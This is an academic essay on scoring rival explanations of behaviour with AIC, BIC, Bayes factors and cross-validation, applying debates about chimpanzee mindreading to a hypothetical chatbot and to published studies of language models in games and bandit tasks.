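Researchers can observe how often A follows P, but they can't observe the belief B. Sober assumes that the situation, together with the animal's other mental states, determines the belief, so that Pr(B | P) = 1. The right-hand side then reduces to Pr(A | B), which researchers can estimate from the observed frequencies. He doesn't see how else to make the hypotheses identifiable.

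For the chatbot, this means that the system takes every user who misspells the term for a novice and every user who cites a paper for an expert, which is a strong assumption. Without it, the user-knowledge hypothesis has eight parameters: the two rates of giving definitions and, for each of the six cues, the chance that the system takes the user for a novice. There are only six observed frequencies to fix them, so many different settings fit the replies equally well, as in the earlier version with a single chance of misjudgement.

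The eight numbers can produce any six rates of giving definitions, so this version allows exactly the same predictions as the cue list. Counting all eight parameters gives an AIC of 302.83 in outcome A. Counting only the six quantities that the replies can determine gives 298.83, the same as for the cue list. User-knowledge beat the cue list in outcome A because it combined a claim about what the system represents with a claim that the system's judgement of each kind of user never varies.

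She could relax the second claim if she had separate evidence about those judgements. For example, she might show the system the same messages in another session and ask whether each user knows the term, though she would have to assume that its answers reflect the estimate it uses when it replies. A Bayesian could put priors on all eight parameters and average over them, since a marginal likelihood doesn't require unique best values, but the result would depend on aspects of the priors that she can't test with the replies.

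### How a lower-level hypothesis can win

The simplest case is the one in Sober's refined principle, where the lower-level hypothesis is nested in a higher-level one and fits about as well. Suppose the experimenter varies the jargon in a message separately from whether the user claims to know the term, and collects 50 replies to each combination. The number with a definition might be:

| | User claims to know the term | User says they don't know it |
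|---|---|---|
| Message with jargon | 10 | 13 |
| Message without jargon | 41 | 44 |

The hypothesis that only jargon matters has two rates. Allowing the user's knowledge to matter as well takes four rates and improves the fit by just 0.6 units, so AIC favours jargon alone by 2.8 points and BIC by 9.4. But if we swap the labels, so that the counts of 10 and 13 come from users who claim to know the term and the counts of 41 and 44 from users who don't, the hypothesis that only the user's knowledge matters wins by the same margins.

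A lower-level hypothesis can also score better if the details of the mechanism fix its parameters in advance. Suppose the chatbot's developers had reported that, in their training examples, 87% of replies to messages without jargon contained a definition, compared with 25% of replies to messages with jargon. The hypothesis that the system reproduces these frequencies, depending on whether a message contains jargon, would then have no free parameters. In outcome A its AIC is 289.81, nearly four points better than that of user-knowledge, and the Bayes factor in its favour is about 150. Lower-level mechanisms may have this advantage fairly often, since it is easier to count training examples than to measure beliefs. But a theory of how the system represents its users would score just as well if it had predicted the same frequencies.

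Finally, background knowledge may support a prior in favour of the lower-level mechanism. The jargon hypothesis and user-knowledge have the same marginal likelihood, so an investigator who considers one four times as probable as the other before seeing the replies should still do so afterwards. Fitzpatrick accepts that such priors are reasonable in particular cases. For example, thinking about one's own mental states is probably too demanding for a fruit fly's tiny brain.

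Fitzpatrick rejects attempts to turn this into a general rule. Sara Shettleworth defends the canon because simple learning processes are known to be widespread among animals. Fitzpatrick replies that researchers still dispute how much behaviour those processes can explain. Peter Carruthers argues that thinking about one's own mental states is probably rare because it requires first-order reasoning and a lot of cognitive effort. Fitzpatrick thinks it is too early to know how rare it is, and the argument is weaker for close relatives of a species that certainly has the ability.

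He proposes replacing the canon with a rule he calls Evidentialism, under which researchers should not endorse any explanation, higher-level or lower-level, unless the evidence favours it over the alternatives. Evidence includes background information. For example, if an investigator knows that a chatbot runs on a few hundred keyword rules, she has good reason to doubt that it tracks what users know, but that reason does not apply to a large language model.

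### The logical problem

The seventh message tests the jargon hypothesis against user-knowledge. If the system defines the term for the novice who pastes in jargon, a sceptic can revise the jargon hypothesis and propose that the system reacts only to jargon in the user's own words. The revised hypothesis fits all seven messages as well as user-knowledge does, so the two are tied again. Because the sceptic chose the revision to fit the new result, she should test it on fresh replies, but it may well pass.

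In the debate over whether chimpanzees read minds, this is known as the logical problem. The Brains Blog's introduction to a symposium on the subject gives Robert Lurz's definitions of the two sides. On the mind-reading hypothesis, chimpanzees use mental concepts such as seeing to predict what others will do. On the behaviour-reading hypothesis, they have no mental concepts and make these predictions from what they know about how behaviour relates to observable circumstances. According to a passage quoted in the lecture slides *Nonhuman Mindreading*, an animal has to base any judgement about another's mind on observable cues, so every mind-reading hypothesis has a behaviour-reading counterpart in which the animal uses the same cues directly.

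Clatterbuck (2015), in *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models*, argues that Sober's approach does not adequately answer this problem. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, explains how the advantage in parameters could disappear. Sober gives the first-order animal a separate rule for each kind of barrier. Andrews, following Lurz, suggests that the animal could instead group all these situations under one non-mental concept, such as whether the food is in the dominant's direct line of gaze. It would then need only two rates, and the two hypotheses would make the same predictions. She complains that neither side in the debate has stated its parameters, so each hypothesis is a catch-all that can fit many different results.

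In earlier studies, chimpanzees stealing food from a human had preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. To get around the problem, Sober later proposed giving the same animals both choices within a short time. If a single belief about being noticed causes both preferences, an animal that chooses the opaque tunnel should be more likely to choose the quiet door. If the animal has learned two unrelated rules, the choices should be independent once the researcher has fixed what it can see and hear. The hypotheses would then define different families of distributions, so their scores could differ.

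Andrews replies that a behaviour-reader could use a concept of detection to make this connection too. Detection doesn't require a mind, since litmus paper detects acid. An animal might have learned that it keeps its food when others don't detect it, and that lesson would link the tunnel with the trapdoor just as a concept of noticing would. The two hypotheses would again predict the same correlation.

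Fitzpatrick's *The Primate Mindreading Controversy* had already raised a worry about such a concept. A behavioural substitute for seeing must be broad enough to cover every situation the animal handles correctly, but not so broad that the animal could hardly have acquired it, and it must not be a mental concept under another name. Fitzpatrick doubts that anything meets all three conditions. Andrews in effect gives up the last one. She argues that, in some cases, knowing the behavioural regularities just is knowing about mental states, so a sceptic has no separate mental component to remove.

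This seems right for the chatbot too, at least for its behaviour. If a sceptic has revised "reacts to jargon" until it predicts the same reply as user-knowledge to every message anyone can devise, no score based on replies could show which is right. Any remaining disagreement is about what happens inside the system.

Clatterbuck's own answer applies model selection to the mental models that chimpanzees themselves use to predict behaviour, and she argues that this reveals an adaptive advantage of mind-reading. There might be one because, by Akaike's reasoning, an animal that has to learn two quantities from a limited number of encounters will overfit less than one that has to learn six. But the same seems true of an animal that groups those encounters under a non-mental concept, so the advantage may come from the grouping.

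### When background theory does the work

Fitzpatrick distinguishes several senses in which the two sides of the chimpanzee debate could call their explanations simpler. A mind-reading explanation is simpler if simplicity means explaining many responses by a single concept, explaining chimpanzees in the same way as humans who behave similarly, or positing one ability inherited from a common ancestor instead of two that evolved separately. A behaviour-reading explanation is simpler if simplicity means attributing fewer or less sophisticated representations to the animal. Fitzpatrick sees no principled way to weigh these senses against each other. Like Norton, he thinks that when an appeal to simplicity is convincing, it is convincing because of some background assumption. Sober has defended a similar view, although in his chapter on animal minds he sets it aside to see what the more general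 methods of model selection can do.

Fitzpatrick applies this to an argument by Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who object that behaviour-reading requires a new rule for almost every experiment. He says their argument is plausible because the animals may never have had the chance to learn some of these rules, not because there are so many of them. If chimpanzees have little experience of transparent barriers, a behaviour-reader has no way to know that a barrier's transparency will affect what a dominant chimpanzee does, whereas an animal with a concept of seeing could work it out.

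We can test the assumption that chimpanzees pick up behavioural rules easily. In one condition of a study by Alicia Melis and colleagues, an arbitrary cue predicted what a competitor would do, and the researchers rewarded chimpanzees for responding to it, but the chimpanzees did not learn to use it. This counts somewhat against the assumption, though Fitzpatrick does not consider it conclusive. He also suggests checking whether irrelevant changes, such as to the colour of a transparent barrier, disrupt their choices.

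This argument is harder to make about a language model, because its training text is so large that it may have contained examples of almost any rule. To show that the chatbot could not have learned a link between pasted jargon and definitions, an experimenter would have to know what was in the training text, which developers rarely publish.

### Parsimony arguments against minds in language models

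People also appeal to parsimony to argue that language models have no mental states at all. They say that a model's training to predict the next token (a word or part of one) fully explains what it writes, so there is no need to add beliefs or reasoning. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for this argument to work. The explanations must compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the non-mental explanation must be the better of the two.

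Grzankowski and colleagues think lower-level and higher-level explanations often don't compete. We explain human actions both by what people want and by what their neurons do, and most of us don't conclude that the second explanation makes the first superfluous. Saying that a chatbot is only multiplying matrices may likewise describe the same process at a lower level. Training on next-token prediction doesn't exclude reasoning either. A system that has to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can do so by working out the conclusion. But Grzankowski and colleagues allow for exceptions. If a system's training text includes people's descriptions of their conscious experiences, this plausibly explains why the system produces such descriptions, and that explanation competes with the claim that it is conscious.

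Where the explanations do compete, the usual reason for preferring the non-mental one is that it posits fewer entities. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that parsimony decides between them only if they are otherwise equally good. They consider next-token prediction uninformative as an explanation because it would account for any output. The claim that a system can reason about other people's beliefs at least implies that it should pass other tests of that ability.

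In the chatbot example, suppose "it is just predicting the next token" means that the system could give definitions at any rate for each of the six messages. The claim then defines the same family as the cue list, and in outcome A the Bayes factor favoured user-knowledge over the cue list by 250. Positing no mental states doesn't improve the claim's score, because none of the criteria counts mental states. If the claim implies nothing about the rates, it is compatible with every hypothesis in the example and nobody can score it.

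Defenders of mental explanations face the same demand. The claim that a system can reason about other people's beliefs doesn't imply how often it should pass a given test. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a system may have an ability and still fail to show it. Language models, for example, have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than separate letters. This excuse has independent support, since anyone can check how the system divides up words. But if a defender proposes a new obstacle to explain each failure, each obstacle adds a parameter, just as the separate rate for misspelled terms does.

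The claim that a system relies on superficial pattern matching is a better rival than next-token prediction because it does imply a testable prediction. Grzankowski and colleagues note that, if the claim is right, performance should drop after small changes to a test. A general ability to reason about beliefs should survive most such changes. Once both sides say how large a drop they expect, an investigator can score the two claims on the same results.

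## What has been found when AI behaviour was scored in this way?

Researchers have scored rival explanations of simulated agents and language models, and lower-level and higher-level hypotheses have each scored better in some comparisons. In an early example, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) examined whether a moving object pursues a goal or only reacts to what is in front of it.

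### Pursuing a goal or reacting

The object is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small maze with four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, each move depends only on the triangle's last move and on the kind of cell in front of it, such as a wall or an empty space. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and usually steps along a shortest route to it. Orseau and colleagues gave the two hypotheses equal prior probability, so the Bayes factor is also the ratio of their probabilities after the triangle's moves are observed.

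The device hypothesis is lower-level but has many more parameters than the agent hypothesis. The device has separate probabilities for the four possible moves in each of 24 contexts (four last moves times six kinds of cell), which gives 72 free parameters. The agent has one free parameter, the rate at which it fails to take a best move, plus a choice among four goals.

With flat priors, a device's marginal likelihood for T identical moves in one context is 6 / [(T + 1)(T + 2)(T + 3)], which is 1/286 for ten moves. If five of the ten moves belong to one context and five to another, each set contributes a factor of 1/56 and the total falls to 1/3,136, because the reaction to each context has to be learned separately. For an agent that takes the only best move every time, the ten moves contribute a factor of 1/11 and the choice of goal contributes 1/4. The total of 1/44 stays the same however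 many contexts the route passes through. Contexts that the triangle never meets do not lower the device's marginal likelihood, so this measure penalises the device less than BIC, which would penalise all 72 parameters.

The scores below are negative logarithms of the marginal likelihood, so lower is better.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
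| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Follows walls, turning when it meets one | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

On the straight path, the agent hypothesis is about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis. On the circle, the device hypothesis is more probable. A device needs only four reactions to trace a tight circle, one for each possible last move, so the formula gives it a penalty of about 18 units over 25 steps. The agent hypothesis has a larger penalty on the circle than the 34.66 units for guessing every move at random.

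Random guessing would also have beaten both hypotheses on the random path, with a score of 138.63. Because random guessing was not a candidate, the device hypothesis received a probability of 92%, which means only that it scored better than the agent hypothesis.

The result for the changed goal depends on how the researchers wrote the agent hypothesis. An agent that must keep one goal throughout scores 92.14 and loses heavily to the device. The winning version may drop its goal at any step, with a probability that falls as the path gets longer. Orseau and colleagues based this addition on earlier research, which had found that people often change goals midway, and not on the triangle's path. Somebody could similarly rescue the agent hypothesis on the wall-following path by adding the goal of avoiding walls, which was not among the four goals.

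The device hypothesis is at a disadvantage too, because the agent is assumed to know the whole maze and be able to work out the shortest route to any balloon, but neither ability counts as a parameter. Orseau and colleagues warn that almost everything may look like an agent if the prior also penalises devices for computing time, and they suggest penalising goals more heavily to compensate. The problem disappears if the devices include every possible computer program, each weighted by its length. One of those programs is a planner, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed amount to the length of the description, however long the path.

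Orseau and colleagues chose the paths themselves, so the experiment tested the method, not a trained AI system. They informally discussed one trained system, the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This network can play well by reacting to the current board without searching ahead. Describing it as a mechanism takes a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short, so even a purely reactive system can be simpler to describe in terms of goals.

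### Dividing behaviour into goals and planning

In the maze, the researchers had fixed in advance how an agent plans, leaving only its goal and its reliability unknown. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considered the case where the planning is also unknown. Many combinations of goal and planning method then lead to the same behaviour. For example, a triangle that goes straight to a balloon may want to reach it and plan perfectly, or it may want to stay away from it and always choose the worst possible move for doing so.

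The two pairs give the same probability to every path, so only a prior can separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a prior favouring short descriptions is not enough to rule out the perverse pair. Reversing the goal and the planning takes little more than two minus signs, so the perverse description is hardly any longer than the sensible one. A third description, with no goal and just a fixed way of responding, is also about as short as any that produces the behaviour.

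They concluded that we need further assumptions about how goals and behaviour are related, and that behaviour alone can't provide them. In the chatbot example, "it wants to please" scored better than some rival explanations only if we also assumed that the chatbot chooses replies that serve its aims. Without that assumption, the explanation that it wants to annoy its users but consistently picks the wrong replies for doing so would score the same.

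### Reward, expectation and the opponent's expectation

In the preprint *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) scored language models on hypotheses ordered by how much each attributes to the player. They collected 2,099 runs from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google systems between August and October 2025 and compared them with 251 people.

The first task was the inspection game. The language model played an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while a computer program played an employer who chose whether to inspect. The employee did better by shirking if the employer didn't inspect, and by working if the employer did. The program tracked the employee's choices and also accounted for how its own past choices would affect what the employee expected. Each run lasted 150 rounds.

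The researchers compared four hypotheses:

- No learning: the employee works at a fixed rate, whatever has happened before.
- Reward learning: it repeats whatever has paid well and represents nothing about the employer.
- First-order belief, known as fictitious play: it estimates how often the employer inspects and responds to that.
- Second-order belief, known as influence play: it also considers what the employer expects of it, and how its own choices change that expectation.

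Suppose a player with a first-order belief thinks there is a 50% chance the employer won't inspect, and has a learning rate of 0.3. If the employer doesn't inspect, its estimate moves 30% of the way towards certainty, to 65%, and shirking becomes more attractive. A reward learner changes only the value of the action it took. A player with a second-order belief reasons that after seeing it work, the employer will expect more work and be less likely to inspect.

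Reward learning and first-order belief both have two parameters for each run, a learning rate and a measure of how consistently the player chooses the better option. Second-order belief adds a third, the weight given to the employer's expectations, and is the same as first-order belief when that weight is zero. Unlike in Sober's chimpanzee case, the higher-level hypothesis has more parameters, so it can't score better because of a lighter penalty.

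### Leave-one-out scoring

Sohail and colleagues compared the hypotheses by leave-one-out cross-validation. This means fitting a hypothesis to all the observations except one, recording the probability it gives to the missing one, and repeating this for every observation. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities and multiplying the sum by −2 gives a score on the same scale as AIC. But researchers usually fit the hypothesis only once and approximate the effect of leaving each observation out.

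For the chatbot, we can calculate the leave-one-out score exactly. Suppose x of the N replies to a cue contain a definition. With a flat prior, each of those x replies has probability x/(N + 1) when predicted from the other replies, instead of the best-fitting x/N. Over all N replies, this lowers the log-likelihood by N ln(1 + 1/N), which is 0.990 when N is 50 and 0.997 when N is 150, almost the same as AIC's penalty of 1 per parameter. In outcome A, the leave-one-out scores are 293.71 for user-knowledge and 298.71 for the cue list, and the AIC scores are 293.72 and 298.83.

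Leave-one-out scoring does not need a parameter count, which helps with hypotheses like those of Sohail and colleagues. They assumed that the parameters for individual runs scatter around a group average, and estimated that the scatter between runs of the same language model was close to zero. A hundred runs of GPT-5 therefore have a hundred second-order weights, but these give the hypothesis little more freedom than a single shared weight would.

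### Which hypothesis won

The table shows the winning hypothesis for each group and its lead, which is the improvement in leave-one-out log-likelihood over the no-learning hypothesis. The last two columns are explained below.

| Player | Winner | Lead over no learning | Rounds working, observed | Rounds working, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Second-order belief | 60 | 33.6% | 35.2% |
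| DeepSeek | Reward learning | 100 | 1.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reward learning | 148 | 4.8% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No learning | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | Second-order belief | 1,153 | 34.3% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | First-order belief | 2,307 | 39.6% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | Second-order belief | 721 | 46.6% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | Second-order belief | 1,270 | 23.4% | 26.1% |

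With ordinary prompts, GPT-5 was the only language model for which a hypothesis about beliefs won. It also earned about as much as people, while the other three earned much less. In the last three rows, the prompt asked the system to predict the employer's choice in every round, and hypotheses about beliefs won in all three.

A large lead does not mean that the winning hypothesis predicts individual choices well. GPT-5's leave-one-out score of 16,782 covers 15,000 choices, which means the hypothesis typically gave a probability of 57% to the choice GPT-5 made. The figure for people is 54%, and a coin toss would give 50%. For DeepSeek it is about 95%, but only because DeepSeek shirked in nearly every round. The leads are also measured against the no-learning hypothesis, so they don't show by how much second-order belief beat first-order belief.

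### Simulating the winner

For each winning hypothesis, Sohail and colleagues then drew 2,000 sets of parameter values from its posterior and simulated every run with each set. They compared the simulations with the real data on three measures: how often the employee worked, how often it changed its choice, and how much it earned. A hypothesis passed on a measure if more than 97.5% of the simulated averages were within five percentage points of the observed average.

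For people, the second-order belief hypothesis passed all three checks. For DeepSeek with ordinary prompts, the reward learning hypothesis failed badly, as the real system worked in 1.4% of rounds and the simulated one in 66%. GPT-4.1 had a similar mismatch. GPT-5's winning hypothesis reproduced how often the system worked and how much it earned, but the simulated employee changed its choice in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for the real one.

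A hypothesis can have the best prediction score and still fail to reproduce the behaviour, because leave-one-out scoring predicts each choice from the real history of the game. DeepSeek's history was almost all shirking, which kept the predictions close to what it did next. In a simulation, each choice depends on the simulated learner's own earlier choices. The simulated learner drifted towards working and earned about 50% more than DeepSeek. DeepSeek kept shirking even though this earned it little, which one would hardly expect from a system that learns from rewards.

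The list may have been missing a better hypothesis, which is that DeepSeek simply tended to repeat its previous choice. This habit hypothesis has two parameters, the chance of switching from shirking to working and the chance of switching back. Values of 0.2% and 14% would reproduce both DeepSeek's 1.4% rate of working and the 0.4% of rounds in which it changed its choice. We can estimate the hypothesis's score from the published averages if we assume that DeepSeek switched equally often in each direction.

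| Score, lower is better | Published winner | Habit hypothesis, rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 708 | 300 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2,557 | 2,050 |
| GPT-5 | 16,782 | 18,700 |

Treating the first choice in each run as a coin toss would add 69 points to the first two estimates and 139 to the third, which changes none of the comparisons. The estimates come from rounded figures, but the gaps between them are wide. They suggest that a habit of repeating the last choice explains DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 better than reward learning does, while GPT-5's result still holds. In the first two cases, an even lower-level hypothesis would then have won because it fit the data better, not because of its level.

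### Rock-paper-scissors

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three computer opponents with strategies of different depths. The simplest relied on past choices, the second responded to a player who did that, and the third looked one step further ahead. Language models chose among the letters J, Q and Z in place of the usual words, because earlier work had found that the models favour some of those words.

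This time Sohail and colleagues compared six hypotheses, three of which matter most here. Fictitious play has two parameters. ToMk ("theory of mind" at level k) has three, and describes a player who simulates opponents who reason at increasing depth and adjusts its confidence in them by a rule of thumb. CHASE, short for Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment, has five, and describes a player who uses Bayes' rule to work out how deeply the current opponent reasons, then responds accordingly.

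The researchers fitted each hypothesis by maximum likelihood, calculated AIC and BIC, and chose a winner for each group by random-effects Bayesian model selection. Adding up all the players' scores would be simpler, but one unusual player can then decide the result. Suppose nine players each favour hypothesis A by 2 units of log-likelihood and a tenth favours B by 30. The sum favours B by 12, although A is better for nine of the ten players. The random-effects method allows different players to follow different hypotheses and estimates how common each hypothesis is. It reports the probability that a given hypothesis is the most common of the candidates, corrected for the possibility that the apparent differences are due to chance.

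This probability was 1.00 for CHASE in people and in DeepSeek with ordinary prompts, and 1.00 for ToMk in GPT-5. When the prompt asked DeepSeek to predict its opponent, the probability was 0.99 for fictitious play.

For GPT-5, the parameter penalty decided the choice between ToMk and CHASE. CHASE had the best raw likelihood across all the groups, but for GPT-5 its fit was statistically indistinguishable from that of ToMk, which has two fewer parameters. With 120 rounds per player, CHASE would need to beat ToMk's log-likelihood by more than 2 units per player to have the better AIC, or by more than 4.8 to have the better BIC. In both models the player reasons about its opponent's reasoning, so this was a choice between two higher-level explanations, and the penalty did not favour a lower-level one.

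Sohail and colleagues still used CHASE to study GPT-5's beliefs from round to round, because ToMk does not provide them. By this measure, GPT-5 adapted correctly to all three opponents, while people struggled with the most sophisticated one. However, CHASE had lost the comparison, and the researchers had to leave out 45% of rounds across all groups because no belief was dominant. After correction for multiple tests, players who adapted correctly more often did not earn significantly more in any group.

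DeepSeek's results differed between the two games, so one cannot infer its general level of reasoning from either. In the inspection game, it looked like a reward learner, and asking it to predict its opponent moved the best-scoring hypothesis up to first-order belief. In rock-paper-scissors, the most elaborate hypothesis tested best fitted its ordinary behaviour, and the same kind of prompt moved the best-scoring hypothesis down to fictitious play. DeepSeek also did worse than people in rock-paper-scissors, even though a higher-level hypothesis fitted its play best.

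### What the game results depend on

Asking the system for a prediction instructs it to do part of what the winning hypotheses describe. According to one account of the procedure, the system's prediction then determined its choice. If so, its choices had to follow its expectations about the opponent, and a hypothesis based on those expectations had a large advantage from the start. Such a hypothesis could win even if the expectations were inaccurate. Second-order belief won for Gemini, for example, which predicted the employer's choices less accurately than a coin toss would have.

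Another problem is that Sohail and colleagues treated runs of the same system as separate participants. They set the temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, to zero for every system except GPT-5. Fifty runs of the same system with the same prompt are then much more alike than fifty people. In rock-paper-scissors, where each run faced only one opponent, the researchers also combined three runs into one participant. They found no sign that the grouping affected the parameter estimates, but this does not make the participants more independent. Like the fault that recorded every chatbot reply twice, similar runs can make modest evidence look overwhelming. A probability of 1.00 for a winning hypothesis shows mainly that the pattern recurs when someone runs the same system again.

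Another problem is that the language models saw only the last ten rounds, while people had to rely on their own memory. In the hypotheses, estimates carry over from round to round without limit. If an estimate moves 5% of the way towards each new observation, 60% of its weight comes from before the last ten rounds, which the system can no longer see. A hypothesis with such slow learning could predict the choices well, but it could not literally describe how the system made them.

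### Slot machines and stubborn choices

Other researchers have studied choices without an opponent. In a bandit task, the player chooses repeatedly between options whose payoffs it has to discover. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets where they might find gold. Each system played 200 games of 100 rounds under every combination of payoffs and randomness settings.

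Even when both planets paid off 25% of the time, the systems usually settled on one of them. At the least random setting, DeepSeek chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 97% of its games, Gemini in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. People given a similar task split their choices about evenly.

Wang and colleagues explained this with a single reward-learning hypothesis. It has a learning rate and an "inverse temperature", which measures how consistently the player picks the option it values more. The estimated learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.33, and in nearly every condition the inverse temperature was just below 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. They concluded that the systems learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. They also suggested testing hypotheses that include a tendency to repeat choices, to see whether the inverse temperatures near the limit reflect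 how the systems choose or are a sign that the hypothesis is wrong.

A short calculation supports the second possibility. If a win counts as 1, a planet that gives a reward 25% of the time has a learned value of about 0.25, while one the player has never visited has a value of 0. At the inverse temperature limit of 5, the reward-learning hypothesis predicts that the player will choose the favoured planet only 78% of the time. But DeepSeek stayed with its choice after about 97% of its losses, and matching that would take an inverse temperature of about 14. When the better planet gave a reward 75% of the time, the same limit allows a probability of 98%, close to what DeepSeek did. The hypothesis therefore has trouble in the condition where DeepSeek's persistence is most puzzling, and no score could reveal this because the comparison included no rival hypothesis.

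*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a nested series of hypotheses about how players choose. In the first, choices depend only on estimated payoffs, with some randomness. The second adds a bonus for options about which the player is uncertain, and the third also adds a tendency to repeat the last choice. The researchers left out one player at a time and scored each hypothesis on how well it predicted all of that player's choices from the other players' choices. No hypothesis scored best for every language model, but the fullest one always came close to the best score, so the researchers used it to compare all the players.

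With two options and fixed payoffs, the uncertainty bonus was 1.08 for people. It was −0.11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 1.67 when the model was prompted to think out loud. With four options whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, the bonus was 0.88 for people and negative for all eleven language-model set-ups, from −2.5 to −10.5. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the language models failed to explore uncertain options effectively in the harder task. Some still did well. DeepSeek-R1, for example, fell short of the best possible earnings by an average of 1,532 points, compared with 1,509 for people.

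To interpret such numbers, Zhang and colleagues fitted the same hypothesis to algorithms whose rules they knew. One, the upper confidence bound algorithm, always adds a bonus to options it has tried less often. Its fitted bonus was positive in the two-option task (1.40), as it should be, but −9.98 in the four-option task, as if the algorithm avoided uncertainty. This is probably because the algorithm and the hypothesis measure uncertainty differently. The algorithm's bonus depends mainly on how often it has tried an option, whereas under the hypothesis, the player becomes less sure about a neglected option as its payoffs drift.

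When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 players who followed the hypothesis exactly, the fitting procedure recovered all the group-level values to within the expected error. The fitted values can mislead, however, when a player follows some other rule. One algorithm in the study chooses at random with a fixed probability and otherwise takes the option that has given the best rewards so far, so it ignores uncertainty. Over 300 rounds with two options, its fitted uncertainty bonus was −4.5 when it chose at random 10% of the time and +27 when it did so 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the fitted values as a summary of a player's choices in terms of this hypothesis, and not as evidence that a language model thinks as people do. The negative bonuses for language models in the four-option task need the same caution, since an algorithm that seeks out uncertain options also received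 a negative bonus.

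## What does the best score show about the inside of the system?

AIC compares the listed hypotheses by how well they are likely to predict, while BIC and Bayes factors compare them by how probable they are. None of these scores can show from replies alone that a hypothesis's variables correspond to states inside the AI system, such as a state in the chatbot that registers what its user knows.

Even an ordinary statistical hypothesis can predict best without being true. Shalizi points out in *Model Selection* that the "best" family can mean the one that contains the truth or comes closest to it, or the one that will predict new data best. For instance, the user-knowledge hypothesis could predict better than the cue list even if the three novice rates were not exactly equal.

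### Sober's instrumentalism and Dennett's "mild" realism

Instrumentalists value theories as tools for prediction, whereas realists want them to be true. Sober says that AIC "embodies an instrumentalist epistemology" because it can favour a hypothesis that we know to be false. He compares this with the position of Daniel Dennett. Many philosophers read Dennett as an instrumentalist about beliefs and desires, although he calls his own view a "mild and intermediate form of realism".

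Dennett's realism rests on the idea of a real pattern, which a sequence has if some rule can generate it in fewer symbols than it takes to list every item. The chatbot's replies in outcome A pass this test, since the user-knowledge hypothesis encodes 300 of them in about 216 bits. The hypothesis that the system merely reacts to jargon encodes them in the same number of bits. The pattern is real under either description, but the compression doesn't show what produces it.

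Sober limits his instrumentalism to hypotheses with adjustable parameters. A doctor can treat a formula for how smoking and asbestos cause lung cancer as a mere predictive tool without doubting that people smoke. An experimenter can likewise use the user-knowledge hypothesis only to predict replies without denying that the chatbot represents its users. Dennett asked whether explanations in terms of beliefs and desires predict so well because beliefs and desires exist or because they are useful fictions. Sober thinks model selection doesn't address that question.

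Sober is a realist about hypotheses whose parameters have been fitted, because AIC also estimates how close the fitted version is to the truth. But the truth here is the distribution that generates the data, which for the chatbot consists of six rates of giving definitions. The fitted user-knowledge and jargon hypotheses assign the same six rates, so they are equally close to it. Sober's realism therefore gives the experimenter a reason to believe in the rates, but doesn't settle what causes them.

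### Probable compared with what?

In outcome A, the Bayes factor for user-knowledge over the cue list is about 250. If the experimenter considers only these two hypotheses and gives them equal prior probability, the probability of user-knowledge is 99.6%. If she adds the jargon hypothesis and gives all three equal prior probability, it drops to 49.9% on the same replies. The 99.6% figure assumed that one of the first two hypotheses was true.

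Leaving a hypothesis off the list can cause a bigger error than this. For DeepSeek in the inspection game, reward learning scored better than the other hypotheses on the list but failed to reproduce how often DeepSeek chose to work. BIC also compares only the hypotheses on the list.

Even a complete list of behavioural hypotheses would not show which mechanism produces the behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. Each learned to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units whose activations, when swapped for those from a different input, changed the answer to match that input more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in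 one. Nobody could have learned of these differences from the networks' answers, which were always correct.

### New prompts and new versions

AIC also estimates predictive accuracy only for data gathered in the same way as before, a limit that matters a great deal for AI systems. Myrvold and Harper (2002) emphasise in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference* that Akaike's average is over repetitions of the same experiment. In Malcolm Forster's terms, which they use, AIC estimates interpolative accuracy, not extrapolative accuracy, which is accuracy on data from new circumstances.

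They illustrate this with 100 points scattered around a bell-shaped curve, 10e<sup>−x²</sup>, for x between −1 and 1. Within this interval, a sum of five terms, a constant and four sine and cosine waves, tends to fit well, and adding more terms leads to overfitting. But every wave repeats whenever x increases by 2, so at x = 2 the fitted curve is back near its peak of 10, while the true curve has fallen to about 0.2. More data from the original interval would not reveal the problem.

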